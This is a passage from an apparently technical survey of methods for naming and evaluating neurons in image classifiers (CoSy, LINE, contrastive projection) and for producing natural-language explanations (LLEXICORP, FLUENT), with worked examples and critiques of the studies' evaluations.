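If only the 40 neurons had carried information about red skin, the first repair would have removed most of the tint's effect. Other neurons must have carried it too, under different names or none. A developer who trusted the labels and checked only the accuracy on clean pictures would have concluded that the problem was solved. The labels did help with the second repair, because the example pictures of the labelled neurons led to training pictures that contained artefacts.

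### CoSy: drawing the label and watching the neuron

A name that fits a neuron's favourite pictures may still be wrong about the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a way to test it. If a neuron really responds to palm trees, new pictures of palm trees should activate it. CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, works as follows:

1. Give the proposed name to an image generator and make a set of pictures, typically 50.
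2. Run these pictures through the classifier, along with a control set of ordinary photographs on many subjects, and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Measure how well the activations separate the two sets.

For the third step, Kopf and colleagues use the AUC again. With $A_1$ for the activations on generated pictures and $A_0$ for those on control pictures,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}$$

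The numerator is the number of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control picture does. Suppose three generated pictures of palm trees give activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and four control photographs give 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two palm trees give higher activations than all four controls, and the third gives a higher activation than three of them. The generated picture therefore has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, for an AUC of 0.92. A second measure, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, divided by the spread of the control activations.

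Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on neurons in a classifier's output layer, whose correct names are known because each neuron stands for one class. Across four classifiers, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random names. Generated pictures activated the output neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

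They then compared three naming methods on neurons from the second-to-last layer, whose correct names are unknown. MILAN uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect, like SemanticLens, uses CLIP to name neurons. INVERT uses images labeled by humans and picks the label whose images the neuron best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUC over 50 neurons in classifiers trained on ImageNet. Two are convolutional networks and two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

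| Classifier | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

MILAN's names were hardly better than random ones, partly because it produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw in any definite way. Kopf and colleagues accept this as a limit of their test but add that an explanation ought to be understandable. INVERT may have had an advantage, since it chooses names by the same measure CoSy uses to grade them. In ResNet18, all the methods they tried did worse on earlier layers, where neurons respond to simpler patterns that are harder to put into words.

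Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test on SemanticLens, using generated pictures and the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of five classifiers. They say cropping helps SemanticLens name small things, such as object parts, which a method that looks at whole pictures can miss. But when the vocabulary was large, SemanticLens often scored below both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the VGG networks.

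### What a high score leaves open

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures used to score neuron explanations. They paired neurons with their correct concepts, then altered the concept labels in one of two ways. They either deleted half of the labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific, or doubled the number of pictures labelled as containing the concept, which imitates a name that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

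When half of the labels were missing, CoSy's AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of neurons, and its MAD for 60%. Both measures almost always detected names that were too general. A made-up neuron that responds at full strength to every pet and not at all to anything else shows the same weakness. Suppose 3 of 100 control photographs show pets. Generated pictures of dogs all activate the neuron more strongly than the other 97 controls do, which gives "dog" an AUC of 0.97. Generated pictures of assorted pets also get 0.97. The score doesn't reveal that "dog" is too narrow, because the test of that name doesn't check whether the neuron also responds to cats.

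Evaluating a neuron's name by showing people the pictures that activate it most has the opposite weakness, and in the experiments it never detected a name that was too general. Every picture that fits "pet" also fits "animal", so raters will accept both names. SemanticLens builds its vectors from the same sort of pictures, so it is open to a similar mistake.

Five measures passed both tests, including IoU, which Network Dissection uses, and the plain correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. On neurons with known names, correlation was the best at ranking correct names above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 (1 is perfect), against 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for its MAD. But correlation requires knowing whether each picture in a large set contains the concept. Researchers usually get these labels from another CLIP-type model, which brings back the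 dependence the test was supposed to reduce.

Work from 2026 has improved the names and made the limits of the scores clearer. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns CoSy's idea into a search for names. A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the name's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better name, and does this ten times. For one neuron, the search started from labels such as "pool table" and arrived at "weightlifting". For about a quarter of neurons, the highest-scoring name was not in the initial vocabulary.

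LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But LINE's search selects for almost exactly what CoSy measures, and both used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the earlier methods.

To check the names without generated pictures, they used SigLIP to score how well each neuron's name matched real photographs, then correlated those scores with the neuron's activation. LINE still came first overall, which counts against the idea that it had only learned to suit the generator. The correlations were tiny, averaging 0.047 for LINE and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Noise lowers these figures, since SigLIP's scores also vary among pictures that don't contain the concept. Even so, a name with an AUC of 0.95 may describe what strongly activates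 a neuron but predict little of its behaviour on most pictures.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also had an image model remove only the named object from real photographs, then compared the neuron's activation before and after. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that name to nearly zero. In other cases, the editing model left the object in place or damaged the picture, so a failed test could mean that either the name or the edit was wrong. When the edit works, the test is more convincing than one that uses a generated picture, because the scenery that usually accompanies the object is still there.

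A name can pass all of these tests and still be irrelevant to a particular prediction. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto discuss a picture of a cat for which an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, gave the explanation "cushions". That method translates the classifier's features for the whole image into CLIP's space, and the cushions were prominent in the image. Their method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, generates a picture that strongly activates them, and looks for phrases that match this picture. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots".

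Yamauchi and colleagues ran the artificial pictures through the classifier to check that the pictures kept what mattered. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but for 99% after the researchers added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the classifier's features so that only a few units are active at a time.

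The phrases are less reliable than the pictures. Of the 130 candidate phrases for each image, a language model wrote 100 from the class name alone, and a vision-language model wrote the other 30 after seeing the image. Most of the phrases for a cat image therefore describe what a cat is expected to look like. If a classifier recognised cats by something unexpected, the right phrase would have to be among the other 30.

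### One opaque model explaining another

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use classifiers they can understand directly instead of explaining black-box models with a second model. One of her reasons was that the second model can never match the first perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the first. This reason applies to models that imitate a classifier's output, which the CLIP-type model in SemanticLens doesn't do. Its problem is that nobody can say why it judged a set of crops to be closer to one phrase than to another.

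Kopf and colleagues raise this objection against CLIP-Dissect. They consider its names less interpretable than INVERT's because CLIP-Dissect depends on a black box, even though the two methods often score about equally well. A sceptic can look up the human labels or masks that produced a name in INVERT or Network Dissection, but with CLIP can inspect only a cosine between two long vectors.

The worry would matter less if CLIP-type models made few systematic mistakes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the group behind SemanticLens, gives examples of such mistakes. One neuron responded to spider webs, but several methods named it "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all of its top pictures had a spider in the web. SemanticLens labelled another neuron "resort area" when "thatch palm", a tree common at resorts, described it better.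 A person who saw only the same pictures might have made the same errors, so the errors come partly from the pictures and not only from CLIP.

Their remedy, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), adds the missing evidence. For each top picture, it finds the most similar picture in the dataset that activates the neuron less than average, and subtracts what the two have in common. With $u$ for the vector of the top picture, $w$ for that of its counterpart, both of length 1, and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for the strength of the subtraction, the corrected vector is

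$$v = u - \gamma\,\langle u, w\rangle\, w$$

For example, a neuron may respond to cartons even though its top pictures mostly show cats in cartons. In a simplified space with one axis for cartons and one for cats, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ represent the top picture and $w = (0, 1)$ a similar picture of a cat without a carton. Before the correction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. The correction changes $u$ to $(0.6, 0)$ with $\gamma = 1$ and to $(0.6, 0.4)$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, so "carton" scores higher in both cases.

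Bouanani and colleagues then measured how strongly neurons responded to pictures generated from their names. The average response, as a share of the neuron's highest response to any real picture in the dataset, was about 38% with names from SemanticLens, 41% with names from CLIP-Dissect and 43% with names from CSP. The improvement is modest, and for most neurons the generated pictures still produced much less than the maximum response.

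The correction can also go wrong, and one such error does look like a flaw of CLIP itself. For a neuron that responded to elephants, the similar pictures showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed much of the meaning of "animal" in CLIP's space, and the method named the neuron "elephant tree". This is a plant, apparently chosen because its name contains the word "elephant". With the weaker setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the method returned "African elephant".

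Skin pictures were harder. For one neuron, several methods chose a label that meant a magnified photograph of hair or scalp, which describes the photographic technique. Similar pictures that did not activate the neuron were taken with the same technique, so it couldn't be what activated the neuron. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks". But because skin pictures all resemble one another, full-strength subtraction also removed useful information, and with the basic vocabulary CSP scored lower than SemanticLens. This test used the same skin-trained CLIP model as Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma audit, which is a reason to check that audit's labels one by one.

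*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* goes further and rejects CLIP similarity as a measure of how faithfully a description reflects what a model has learned. In its experiments on synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images, no naming procedure was best on all three. A procedure that works on ImageNet may therefore need new tests before a hospital uses it.

Defenders of the approach can answer that even an opaque evaluator can be tested against human judgements, as Dreyer and colleagues did with more than 218 crowd workers. The workers judged, for example, how clearly a neuron's example pictures shared a theme and how similar two sets of pictures were. Scores from CLIP-type models correlated with their answers at above 0.74, and scores from newer models generally matched the answers better than those from older ones. *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts With Objects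 and Language* also reports high agreement between automatic scores and human judgements of whether a concept is coherent. This agreement is useful evidence about perception, but a set of pictures can have a clear theme and still get the wrong label. Output neurons allow a more direct test of the labels because their correct names are known, though success there may not carry over to earlier layers.

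The other answer is to test the names on the classifier. If generated pictures of palm trees fail to activate a "palm tree" neuron, the name is doubtful however confident CLIP was, because the test measures the neuron's own response. The pictures come from a third opaque model, which can introduce errors. If it drew a spider in every web, a neuron that responds only to spiders would pass as a web detector. But a person could notice the spiders by looking at 50 generated pictures. CLIP's mistakes are harder to diagnose because people can't tell from its vectors why it made them.

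The evaluator's opacity is therefore a more serious problem when people accept its label as final than when they treat the label as a guess and test it. In the melanoma audit, Dreyer and colleagues exposed the failed repair without a second model, by tinting the skin red and counting how many more pictures the classifier got wrong.

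## LLEXICORP: a language model checks highlighted regions for non-experts

SemanticLens gives a channel a short name, but people without training in machine learning usually want to know about one picture, in full sentences. LLEXICORP, a 2025 system from Kůr and colleagues, tries to provide this. CRP provides the channels and their heatmaps. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, names the channels, compares each name with the highlighted region, and writes the explanation.

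### From five channels to a summary

The classifier is a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For one picture and its predicted class, the pipeline runs as follows:

1. CRP picks the five channels with the most relevance to the prediction. Each comes with a heatmap on the picture and a set of example pictures to which the channel responds strongly.
2. GPT-4o names each channel from its example pictures.
3. GPT-4o compares the name with the region that the channel's heatmap marks in the original picture, and chooses one of four verdicts on how the two are related.
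4. GPT-4o combines the five descriptions into a summary, which can be technical for experts or plain for everyone else.

Kůr and colleagues sensibly separate naming channels from explaining predictions. A language model that had already been given the prediction "cheeseburger" might identify burgers in example pictures that show something else. Naming the channel first allows for a name that doesn't match the picture.

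Unlike SemanticLens, GPT-4o also doesn't depend on a list of candidate phrases, but the user loses some ways to check the result. With a CLIP-type model, the user can at least see which phrases came second and third and how close they were. GPT-4o returns a single name, and any reasons it gives are also generated text.

A summary of five channels may also leave out much of what decided the prediction, even if it describes each channel correctly. In the ski resort experiment, a VGG-16 without its four most important channels still did clearly better than guessing.

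### Four verdicts

The verdicts in step 3 cover these relations between the name and the region:

- **Direct recognition:** the region shows the named thing.
- **Feature recognition:** the region shows something else that shares a visual feature with it.
- **Co-occurrence:** the region shows something that tends to appear together with the named thing.
- **Misidentification:** the classifier seems to have taken something unrelated for the named thing.

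Several of these can apply at once. Suppose a channel named "green leaves" marks the flank of a chameleon in a picture. Direct recognition is ruled out, but the other three fit: the skin is as green as a leaf, chameleons sit among leaves, and a classifier could mistake a flat green flank for a leaf.

These verdicts imply different things about the classifier. If the colour matters, painting the chameleon brown should weaken the channel's response. If the surrounding leaves matter, moving the green chameleon onto bare sand should weaken it. If the classifier mistakes the flank for a leaf because of its outline, changing the outline should have the largest effect. GPT-4o has to choose between the verdicts without any of these results.

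In the cheeseburger example from Kůr and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled a channel as wooden sticks, then matched it to the French fries in the picture. The mismatch is real, but it is easy to make sense of. Fries are long, thin and light brown, like sticks, and they often come with burgers, so a reader can conclude that the classifier detected the fries and used them as evidence.

That may be what happened. But the channel might respond to any row of thin parallel objects, which would make "wooden sticks" too narrow a name. It might respond to several unrelated things, only one of which appeared in the example pictures. Or the heatmap might be imprecise, and the channel might be responding to something next to the fries. The rules can produce the same reasonable sentence in all these cases, because none of the four verdicts is that the name is wrong. Even "misidentification" attributes the mistake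 to the classifier rather than to GPT-4o's name for the channel, so an observation that should have counted against the explanation becomes part of it.

Co-occurrence is the verdict that most needs a test, because it claims both that two things often appear together in the world and that this classifier learned the association in training and used it here. GPT-4o has good grounds for the first claim, since it has learned from a great deal of text and many pictures that fries accompany burgers. CRP's relevance score supports part of the second claim, that the channel contributed to the prediction, but doesn't show why the channel responded.

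One could test this by removing the fries from the picture and checking whether the score for "cheeseburger" falls, or by showing the classifier fries without a burger, much as Dreyer and colleagues used palm trees without an ox. Replacing the fries with wooden skewers would test whether the shape alone is enough. The pipeline runs none of these tests, so "co-occurrence" is a guess about the classifier, though often a plausible one.

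### What 21 volunteers thought

Kůr and colleagues evaluated the system with a questionnaire, which 21 volunteers completed for eight ImageNet pictures. For each channel, participants saw the heatmap, the example pictures and GPT-4o's description, and chose "agree", "not sure" or "disagree" for four statements. The table gives the share who agreed.

| Statement | Most relevant channel | Other four channels | All five |
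|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits a pattern shared by the example pictures | 94% | 70–77% | 78% |
| The description identifies the highlighted area in the original picture | 85% | 52–58% | 61% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 92% | 58–63% | 67% |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 92% | 56–58% | 65% |

The names fitted the example pictures better than they fitted the picture being explained. Volunteers disagreed outright in 26% of their answers about the highlighted area. Kůr and colleagues conclude that clear and accurate localisation is the bottleneck. But the figures would look the same if the heatmaps were accurate and the names were wrong. A volunteer who sees "wooden sticks" next to highlighted fries is right to disagree, even if the classifier did use the fries. The 61% therefore reflects the combined accuracy of the heatmaps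 and the names.

The researchers also report how often these answers occurred together. Participants accepted both the name and the highlighted area in about 56% of cases, and they called the explanation useful in 89% of those. These cases account for about 50 of the 65 percentage points in the last row. The other 15 points come from the remaining 44% of cases, so when participants doubted the name, the highlighted area or both, they still found the explanation useful about a third of the time. Some may have reasoned that a strange match reveals something strange about the classifier, while others may have found the text convincing.

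In 75% of answers, participants agreed that the final summary was helpful. They agreed that it was more helpful than the separate descriptions in only 33% of answers, disagreed in 33%, and were unsure in the rest. This is disappointing for the part of the output meant for non-experts, although the participants had just read all five descriptions. A summary is more useful to someone who reads nothing else, but the study didn't test that case.

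The eight pictures produced only 40 channel descriptions. Twenty-one people rated the same 40, which is enough to show fairly well what people think of those descriptions, but another eight pictures might have given quite different percentages.

### Ratings with and without a comparison

No participant saw the heatmaps without the text, or with text about the wrong concepts, so the 75% has no baseline. The comparisons within the study are sounder because the same people rated both the top channel and the others, and both the summary and the descriptions. Kůr and colleagues conclude that the results are promising for building greater trust in AI models, but they did not ask participants about trust or test whether participants could tell which predictions deserved it.

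In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) included the missing condition. They showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most, by 0.53 points, for the only image task, a heatmap of a defective circuit board.

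So people feel that such texts help them, and this isn't just a general tendency to agree. But Truss and colleagues measured perceptions, not whether anyone understood the model better. Participants also read in the circuit board text that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. A sentence like that could raise trust even if the rest of the text described the heatmap wrongly.

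A text could also raise readers' confidence merely by being there. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with explanations of forecasts of household energy use. The explanations had scored well for quality, but they didn't improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. They did increase confidence, and a control with placebo text indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The readers were language models standing in for people, and the explanations were about numbers instead of images. The result is therefore more a reason to run the same control on LLEXICORP than evidence about its users.

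The black-border study compared CRP with other explanation methods on a question with a known right answer, assigning 25 people to each method. CRP's low clarity rating alone would not have shown Achtibat and colleagues that it worked better than the alternatives. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, people recognised the border's influence in 74.9% of the cases where it existed, but where it did not, they were right 52.6% of the time, which is close to guessing.

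### Can a prompt make an explanation faithful?

Kůr and colleagues say they designed the prompts to ensure faithfulness. The prompts use examples to show GPT-4o what CRP's output means, and they separate naming from explaining. This can keep the text close to the material GPT-4o receives, and it seems to have mostly worked. In the questionnaire, 83% of answers agreed that the summary contained only information from the separate descriptions, and 7% disagreed. The 83% may be an underestimate, because some participants apparently counted the relevance number as new information.

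But this faithfulness is only to the descriptions. If a description misnames a channel, a summary that follows it exactly repeats the wrong name. A prompt can't reveal that a name is wrong or add information about the classifier that CRP didn't supply. The claim would be fair if it were limited to the step from CRP's output to text.

*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a similar pipeline from the year before and shows how to test more than that. The pipeline takes the ten most relevant neurons of a ResNet18, names them with MILAN, notes roughly where in the picture each one responded, and has GPT-4 turn this list into a paragraph. In the first test, annotators read a paragraph and covered the parts of the picture it mentioned, up to half of the total area. The classifier's prediction changed in 88%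 of cases, compared with 50% and 60% for two methods that write caption-style explanations. In the second test, annotators used the text to choose up to five neurons from a list of names, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The prediction changed in 66% of cases, against about 20% for the other methods.

These results are much stronger evidence that a text points to something the classifier used. But the texts were longer than those of the rival methods, which may have given the annotators more to cover. The classifier was also right on only 41.4% of validation pictures, so its predictions may have been easy to change. The second test is weak evidence that the names are right. If both the text and the list had called the water neuron "bicycles", the annotators would still have picked it, and the prediction would have changed just as often.

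Wojciechowski and colleagues give their language model only the list, not the picture. This has another advantage, because the model has less opportunity to explain away a bad name. One text about a wall clock mentions an hourglass-shaped indent, which is awkward but at least alerts the reader to a possible error. In LLEXICORP, GPT-4o compares the name with the picture, so its text can hide such oddities.

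The step from list to text was fairly reliable. Raters found invented information in 8% of the texts. They found omissions in 44%, partly because the prompt asked for a summary. On a five-point scale for how much insight the texts gave into the decision, five non-experts gave a lower average rating (2.94) than five experts (3.40).

Another approach connects the language model to the classifier through training. In *CAuSE* (2025), a method for classifiers that take both images and text, the language model receives the classifier's internal representation of the input. A copy of the classifier's final part must then reproduce the original prediction from the language model's output. In the same work, fine-tuning a language model on example explanations alone gave poor faithfulness. Reproducing the label is a weak requirement by itself because a text that only named the predicted class could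 meet it. But training penalizes an explanation if the copy can't recover the classifier's prediction from it, and no instruction in a prompt can guarantee this.

### Asking for a yes or a no

A model can also be asked only whether a region matches a name, not how the two are related. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* for features inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is a multimodal language model, not an image classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into features. For each feature, a larger model received the five pictures with the strongest response, with everything outside the active area masked, and described what the areas had in common. GPT-4o then received the highlighted picture and the description, and was told to answer with only a 1 if they were consistent or a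 0 if they were not.

The naming prompt also lets the model answer that it cannot produce a description, for example when only a few scattered spots are highlighted. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses a very similar prompt with the same option. In this approach, a refusal or a 0 counts against the description, which none of LLEXICORP's four verdicts does. The answers are also easy to tally and to compare with human answers.

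Zhang and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale. GPT-4o accepted 89% of the descriptions in 600 test cases. Human experts accepted 75% in 60 samples, with two experts judging each sample. In two of the six concept categories, the experts accepted only 60%, while GPT-4o accepted at least 90%.

The 14-point gap suggests that GPT-4o accepted many wrong descriptions. Suppose the experts are right and their 60 samples are typical of the 600. Then 75% of the descriptions are correct, and even if GPT-4o accepted all of those, the other 14 points must come from the 25% that are wrong. GPT-4o would therefore have accepted at least 56% of the wrong descriptions. This estimate is rough because the experts checked so few samples. If 86% of the descriptions were actually correct, which 60 samples can't rule out, the minimum would fall to about a fifth. Counting the cases where GPT-4o and the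 experts disagreed would be more informative than comparing two averages, because two raters who each accept 75% of the items can still disagree on half of them.

The yes-or-no question also can't show that a name is too broad, because GPT-4o sees only pictures that activate the feature strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in human ratings of such pictures. LLEXICORP names its channels from strongly activating examples too, so its names can be too broad.

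In addition to using GPT-4o's verdict, Zhang and colleagues had a segmentation model outline whatever the description named and compared the outline with the active area. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen pictures. They also took 100 features named for objects, set each one to a high value, showed the model a blank white image and asked what it saw. The answer changed for only 11 features. The researchers point out that such effects depend heavily on the question and that other features may suppress them, so the other 89 names aren't necessarily wrong.

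## FLUENT: explaining a prediction in an expert's vocabulary

FLUENT, the method in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), takes the words for its explanations from an expert, whereas LLEXICORP has a language model choose them. The expert writes rules in advance that state which visible features identify each class. Learned concept detectors and the classifier's own label then determine which rule best fits a given picture.

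### Rules for three groups of bees

The main example is a classifier that sorts photographs of bees into three groups. Each group has one rule, and the rules use four concepts:

- A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
- A hairy leg bee has a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.
- A green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax (the middle part of the body) and pollen on its hind legs, but neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs.

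Mirhaji and colleagues wrote these rules for the experiment and do not offer them as a general guide to bees. The method works as follows:

1. A pretrained network, the backbone, turns each photograph into a list of features. The researchers train a classifier on these features to predict the group, and separately train one detector for each concept.
2. They run the classifier and the detectors on labelled pictures and count each kind of error.
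3. For a new photograph, FLUENT combines the classifier's label with the detections into a score for each rule, and selects the rule with the highest score.
4. For each concept that the rule requires, FLUENT blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time and highlights the patch whose loss leaves the detector's score lowest. For each concept that must be absent, it finds the most similar reference picture that contains the concept and highlights it there.

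For a sweat bee, the user would see the green thorax and the pollen in the photograph, and the fuzzy body and hairy legs on other bees. This is a sensible way around a limitation of heatmaps, which can't highlight something that isn't in the picture.

The classifier and the detectors use the same features separately, so the label does not depend on the concept scores, as it would in a concept bottleneck model. If a pollen detector works well, for example, the features contain information about pollen, but the classifier may not use it.

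### How the detectors' errors enter the confidence

Let $\hat\ell$ be the classifier's label, $\ell(r)$ the class to which rule $r$ belongs, $c_i$ the true state of concept $i$ (present or absent) and $\hat c_i$ what its detector reports. The score of the rule is

$$w(r) = P(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r)) \sum_{\mathbf{c}\,\models\, r}\ \prod_{i \in r} P(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

The sum covers every combination of present and absent concepts that satisfies the rule, using only the concepts the rule mentions. A rule's confidence is its score divided by the total score of all the rules.

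Suppose there are two rules, one that requires a concept and one that excludes it. The concept has a prior of 0.3, meaning that 30% of pictures contain it. Its detector reports it in 90% of the pictures that contain it and 20% of those that don't. The classifier gives the label it has just produced to 80% of pictures from the first rule's class and 10% of pictures from the second's. If the detector reports the concept, the scores are

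$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.216 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.014$$

and the confidence in the first rule is 0.216/0.230, or about 0.94. Much of this comes from the classifier's label. Without the label, the scores would be 0.27 and 0.14, and the confidence would be 0.66. The label multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by 8, and the detection multiplies them by 4.5.

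Now suppose the classifier had produced a different label, for which the likelihoods were 0.1 and 0.8. With the same positive detection, the scores would be 0.027 and 0.112. FLUENT would select the rule that excludes the concept, with a confidence of 0.81, and tell the user that the concept is absent from the picture, even though the detector had found it.

The confidence accounts for how often a detector errs on average, but not for how clear the particular photograph is. FLUENT reduces each detector's output to yes or no before scoring the rules. With three labels and four concepts, a given classifier and its detectors can produce only 48 inputs to the score, so a blurred photograph gets the same confidence as a sharp one if the label and the four answers are the same. The method also assumes that exactly one rule is true of every picture, so a photograph of a wasp would still get one of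 the three bee rules, and the confidences would still add up to 1.

Mirhaji and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can favour shorter rules. The bumble bee rule doesn't mention green heads, so a green head doesn't count against it. For example, the classifier may correctly label a photograph of a sweat bee while three detectors correctly report a green head, pollen and no dense leg hair, and the fourth wrongly reports a fuzzy body. The bumble bee rule then wins with a confidence of 0.94. This figure is based on the paper's measured accuracies for ConvNeXt V2-L, a convolutional network, and assumes that each detector errs equally often in both directions and that the classifier divides its errors evenly between the two wrong groups.

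If the scores of all three rules took the green head and the pollen into account, this would fall to 0.71. The rest of the error comes from treating the concepts as independent, which gives the sweat bee's combination a prior of 2.5% and the bumble bee's 44%, although each group supplies about a third of the pictures.

### Results on invented objects and real bees

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 backbones on two sets of pictures. The synthetic set has three invented classes, 16 invented concepts and two rules per class. The program that drew the pictures recorded which concepts it used, so the correct rule is known. The bee set has 600 test photographs. The table shows some of the results. "Masked pretraining only" means the backbone learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures but did not get the usual further training on labelled pictures.

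| Backbone | Classifier's label correct | Concept detectors correct | Rule correct | Rule's class correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic* | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 0.634 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, masked pretraining only | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 94.0% | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 0.935 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 0.925 |
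| *Bees* | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0.770 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7% | 96.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 0.967 |
| Swin-B (larger pretraining set) | 99.7% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.947 |

The second row shows how much of the result can come from the label alone. The selected rule belonged to the correct class in 94.0% of pictures, even though the detectors were right only 56.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rule itself was right in only 54.0% of pictures, not much better than choosing at random between the class's two rules. A user would have received a detailed rule for the right class, based on concepts the system could hardly detect.

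With better detectors, FLUENT usually found the right one of the two rules. It could do so even when the classifier was poor, as with ResNet-50. But FLUENT doesn't change the classifier's label, and for two thirds of the synthetic pictures with ResNet-50, the rule belonged to a different class from the label it was supposed to explain.

On the bees, the detectors lowered accuracy overall. Each group has one rule, so looking up the rule for the classifier's label would have been right as often as the classifier. FLUENT was right less often with all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, 83 of the 600 rules named a different group from the classifier. The classifier was right 598 times and the rules 515 times, so the classifier must have been right and the rule wrong in all 83 cases.

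Mirhaji and colleagues disclose several weaknesses in the bee data. All 600 test photographs were also in the set they used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Judging by file names, 447 of them came from the same observation as a training picture. Of the 577 entries in the detectors' test sets, 21 duplicated a training picture for the same concept. Nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph. The benchmark marks every sweat bee as carrying pollen, much as Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A detector that correctly reported no pollen on a sweat bee with clean legs would therefore be marked wrong. The bee figures measure agreement with the groups' standard descriptions, and new photographs could give different results.

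They also warn against treating the confidence as the probability that a rule is right. Backbones with higher mean confidence tended to have more accurate rules, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on the synthetic pictures and 0.64 on the bees, but this doesn't show that confidence can be used to identify a single backbone's wrong rules. On the bees, ConvNeXt V2-L has a mean confidence of 0.967 but is right less often than ResNet-50, whose mean confidence is 0.770. The researchers conclude that their results don't justify showing only explanations above some confidence threshold.

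### Justifying a label without describing the classifier

According to Mirhaji and colleagues, the selected rule interprets the evidence by the domain's standards and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, called this kind of explanation a justification, as opposed to an introspective explanation. For example, a justification might be that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes, while an introspective explanation might be that a certain filter was highly active.

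Hendricks and colleagues built a system that wrote a sentence from the image and the predicted species. They trained it by rewarding sentences from which another network could guess the correct species. A sentence could earn that reward by naming a bird's red eye even if the classifier had relied on the water around the bird. The researchers argued that such justifications may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

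*Attentive Explanations* (2016) uses the term "justification" for systems that name distinguishing attributes without access to a specific model. FLUENT has some access to the classifier, through its label, its error rates and the features it shares with the detectors, but this isn't enough to determine what the classifier relied on. Whenever two classifiers with the same backbone and error rates agree on a label, FLUENT gives the same explanation for both, even if one recognises sweat bees by their green thorax and the other by the flowers they visit.

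The highlights also come from the detectors. Blacking out a patch shows how the "pollen" detector responds, but FLUENT never checks whether the classifier's label would change. Some patch always gives the lowest score when blacked out, so FLUENT highlights a patch even when the concept is missing.

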